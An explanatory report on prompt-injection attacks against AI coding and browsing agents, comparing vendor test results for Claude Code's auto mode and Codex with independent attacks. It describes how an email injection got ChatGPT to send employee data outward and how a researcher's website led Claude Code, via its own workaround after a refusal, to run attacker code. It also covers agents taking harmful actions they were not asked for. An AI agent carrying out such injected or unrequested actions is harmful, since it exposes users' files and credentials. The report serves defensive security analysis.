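In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that worked through a user's email. The user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's messages and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. One message looked like a routine follow-up from a colleague but contained instructions to submit an employee's name and address to an outside service that posed as part of the company's compliance system.

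The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, but that rate applies to this request, which helped the attacker by telling the agent to follow up every source on the subject of the email. OpenAI mentions no victims in its account. Safe Url now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, so ChatGPT should block such a transmission or show the user what it is about to send.

According to OpenAI, a filter that looks for malicious text usually misses attacks like this one, because recognising a false business email is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it.

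Users found weaknesses in Atlas within days of its October 2025 release. Fortune (2025) reported that several had posted successful injections on social media. One used hidden actions behind a web page's buttons to copy content to the clipboard. OpenAI's security chief cited logged-out mode, Watch Mode and systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns as safeguards. The resignation-letter attack on Atlas that OpenAI announced two months later harmed nobody because it came from the company's own automated attacker.

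### How carefully people check

Confirmation protects a user only if the user reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic published this evidence to justify replacing most of Claude Code's requests with auto mode.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know which behaviour the study measured, refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), whereas auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

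The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the human and automatic checks together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own computers or projects. ChatGPT's agent also asks about fewer, more important actions, so users may pay more attention to each request. Anthropic's data give some support for this, since Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Even so, a dangerous command is easier to recognise than an email that a well-written injection has disguised as part of the task.

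### A test with no successful attacks

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. To support the change, Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

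The zero success rate is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode or any other safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so no attacker had practised on the agents under test. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions. No attack succeeded in the 72 independent scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true failure rate in scenarios like these could still be up to about 4%.

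The same attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they worked 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which automatically checks the actions Codex proposes. Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may be different.

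Anthropic's announcement also included a less favourable result from a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the action classifier would miss. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult and covered more than prompt injection, but they tested the classifier itself much harder than the 720 attempts did.

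### Rehberger's test of auto mode

Twelve days after the change of default, Rehberger published an attack that worked in most attempts. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes asking Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a website that Rehberger controlled. Claude Code ran the attacker's code on the computer.

The website made each step towards running that code look like a sensible way to finish the summary, but contained no instruction to run it. Claude refused to run a program that the site supplied, but the attack depended on this refusal, because Claude's own workaround then triggered the hidden code.

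The table compares this test with the one that Anthropic commissioned.

| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72 scenarios, developed against Opus 4.7 | Three versions of an attack aimed at Claude Code in auto mode |
| Runs against Opus 5 | 720 | 15 |
| Successful runs | 0 | 10 |
| Counted as a success | An irreversible harmful action, such as stealing data | Running the attacker's code |

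Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for each of two versions of the attack and four in five for a third, or 60% to 80%. With so few runs, the true rate is very uncertain. Pooling all 15 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88%. Even the low end is far from zero, and a single success is enough to show that auto mode can fail.

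Both results can be correct, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*. Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks written for another model succeeded, while Rehberger measured how reliably one attack worked after a skilled person had designed it for this product. Nasr and colleagues found the same difference between known and revised attacks, but here the target was a product in its default configuration.

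Rehberger ran the attack on a prepared machine, so it did no harm to outsiders. The final code opened the calculator, a standard way to prove that an attacker could have run any program. In another version, the code started a second Claude session with its own access to tools. A real attacker could have used the same method to steal files or passwords.

In a few runs, Claude detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode made matters worse by blocking the command. A classifier without the agent's reasons for stopping a process can label the command destructive.

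### Attacks without an instruction

Rehberger's method avoids most of the defences covered so far, because they work by detecting an instruction. The website's responses contained no command to run the code, so refusal training and the injection probe had little to act on. The danger came from the combination of tool calls, but each call was a plausible step towards a summary, so the action classifier had no obvious reason to block it.

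Willison (2026) first presented the case as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction, and now calls it a "confused environment attack". A test that defines prompt injection strictly could leave out such attacks and still be accurate, even though they can let an attacker take over a programmer's computer.

In July, *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a case similar to Rehberger's, in which Claude Code gave an attacker control of a computer while trying to fix an error. The project it was working on contained no malicious code because the researchers had stored the attack elsewhere.

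Conventional injections have also got past auto mode, so the definition does not explain all of auto mode's failures. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents that a user has asked to check the security of a third-party software library. Instructions scattered through the library's source code got Claude Code in auto mode, and Codex in Auto-review, to run the attacker's code. The affected Claude models included Sonnet 5, which had resisted all 720 attempts in the commissioned test. The brief presents a proof of concept, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

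### Anthropic's response

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrased the company as saying that it offers auto mode for convenience and does not guarantee security, because the mode relies on a "best-effort classifier" (quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*). Anthropic had made no public statement about the finding by the beginning of September. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and said that the real protection comes from isolating the agent within the operating system and controlling its network access.

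Rehberger considers this hard to reconcile with publicising a 0.00% success rate. In the August announcement, Anthropic did say that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. Rehberger's attack does not refute that claim, since a user would probably have approved the same harmless-looking steps. But a reader who saw only the 0.00% figure could easily have expected more protection than Anthropic was promising.

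Crosley reports that a Claude Code version released soon afterwards, on September 1, stopped automatically approving several kinds of action, including attempts to evade network restrictions, and began asking before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

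Rehberger and Willison both recommend isolating coding agents from the rest of the computer in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. These measures limit the damage without having to recognise the attack. But they are incomplete too. Crosley notes that a useful agent needs some access to outside information, so something still has to judge what to let through.

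### How often attacks succeed outside tests

None of these cases shows how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Researchers choose which products to study and seldom report attacks that fail. Claude Code appears in several of the disclosures from the summer of 2026, but this may reflect its popularity with researchers as much as its weaknesses. Gavish describes no individual failures in Gemini's products, but this does not mean that Gemini fails less often. Google pays outside researchers to report failures and keeps a catalogue of what they find.

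The companies see far more of the attacks on their live products than any outsider, but they have published little about them. OpenAI says that attackers most often try to get ChatGPT to send private information from a conversation to a third party, and that most such attempts that it knows of fail because the model refuses. It does not say how many attempts it has seen or how many succeeded.

Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, but they count harmful actions caused by the agent's own mistakes as well as any caused by prompt injection. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the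 two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Even complete records would miss some attacks. A company can count the injections its filters block and the thefts its users report, but when an injection makes an agent recommend the wrong apartment, or leak a file and then complete the user's task, no action is blocked and no user complains. OpenAI's statement that most of the attacks it knows of fail does not give a success rate for all attacks, because successful attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed.
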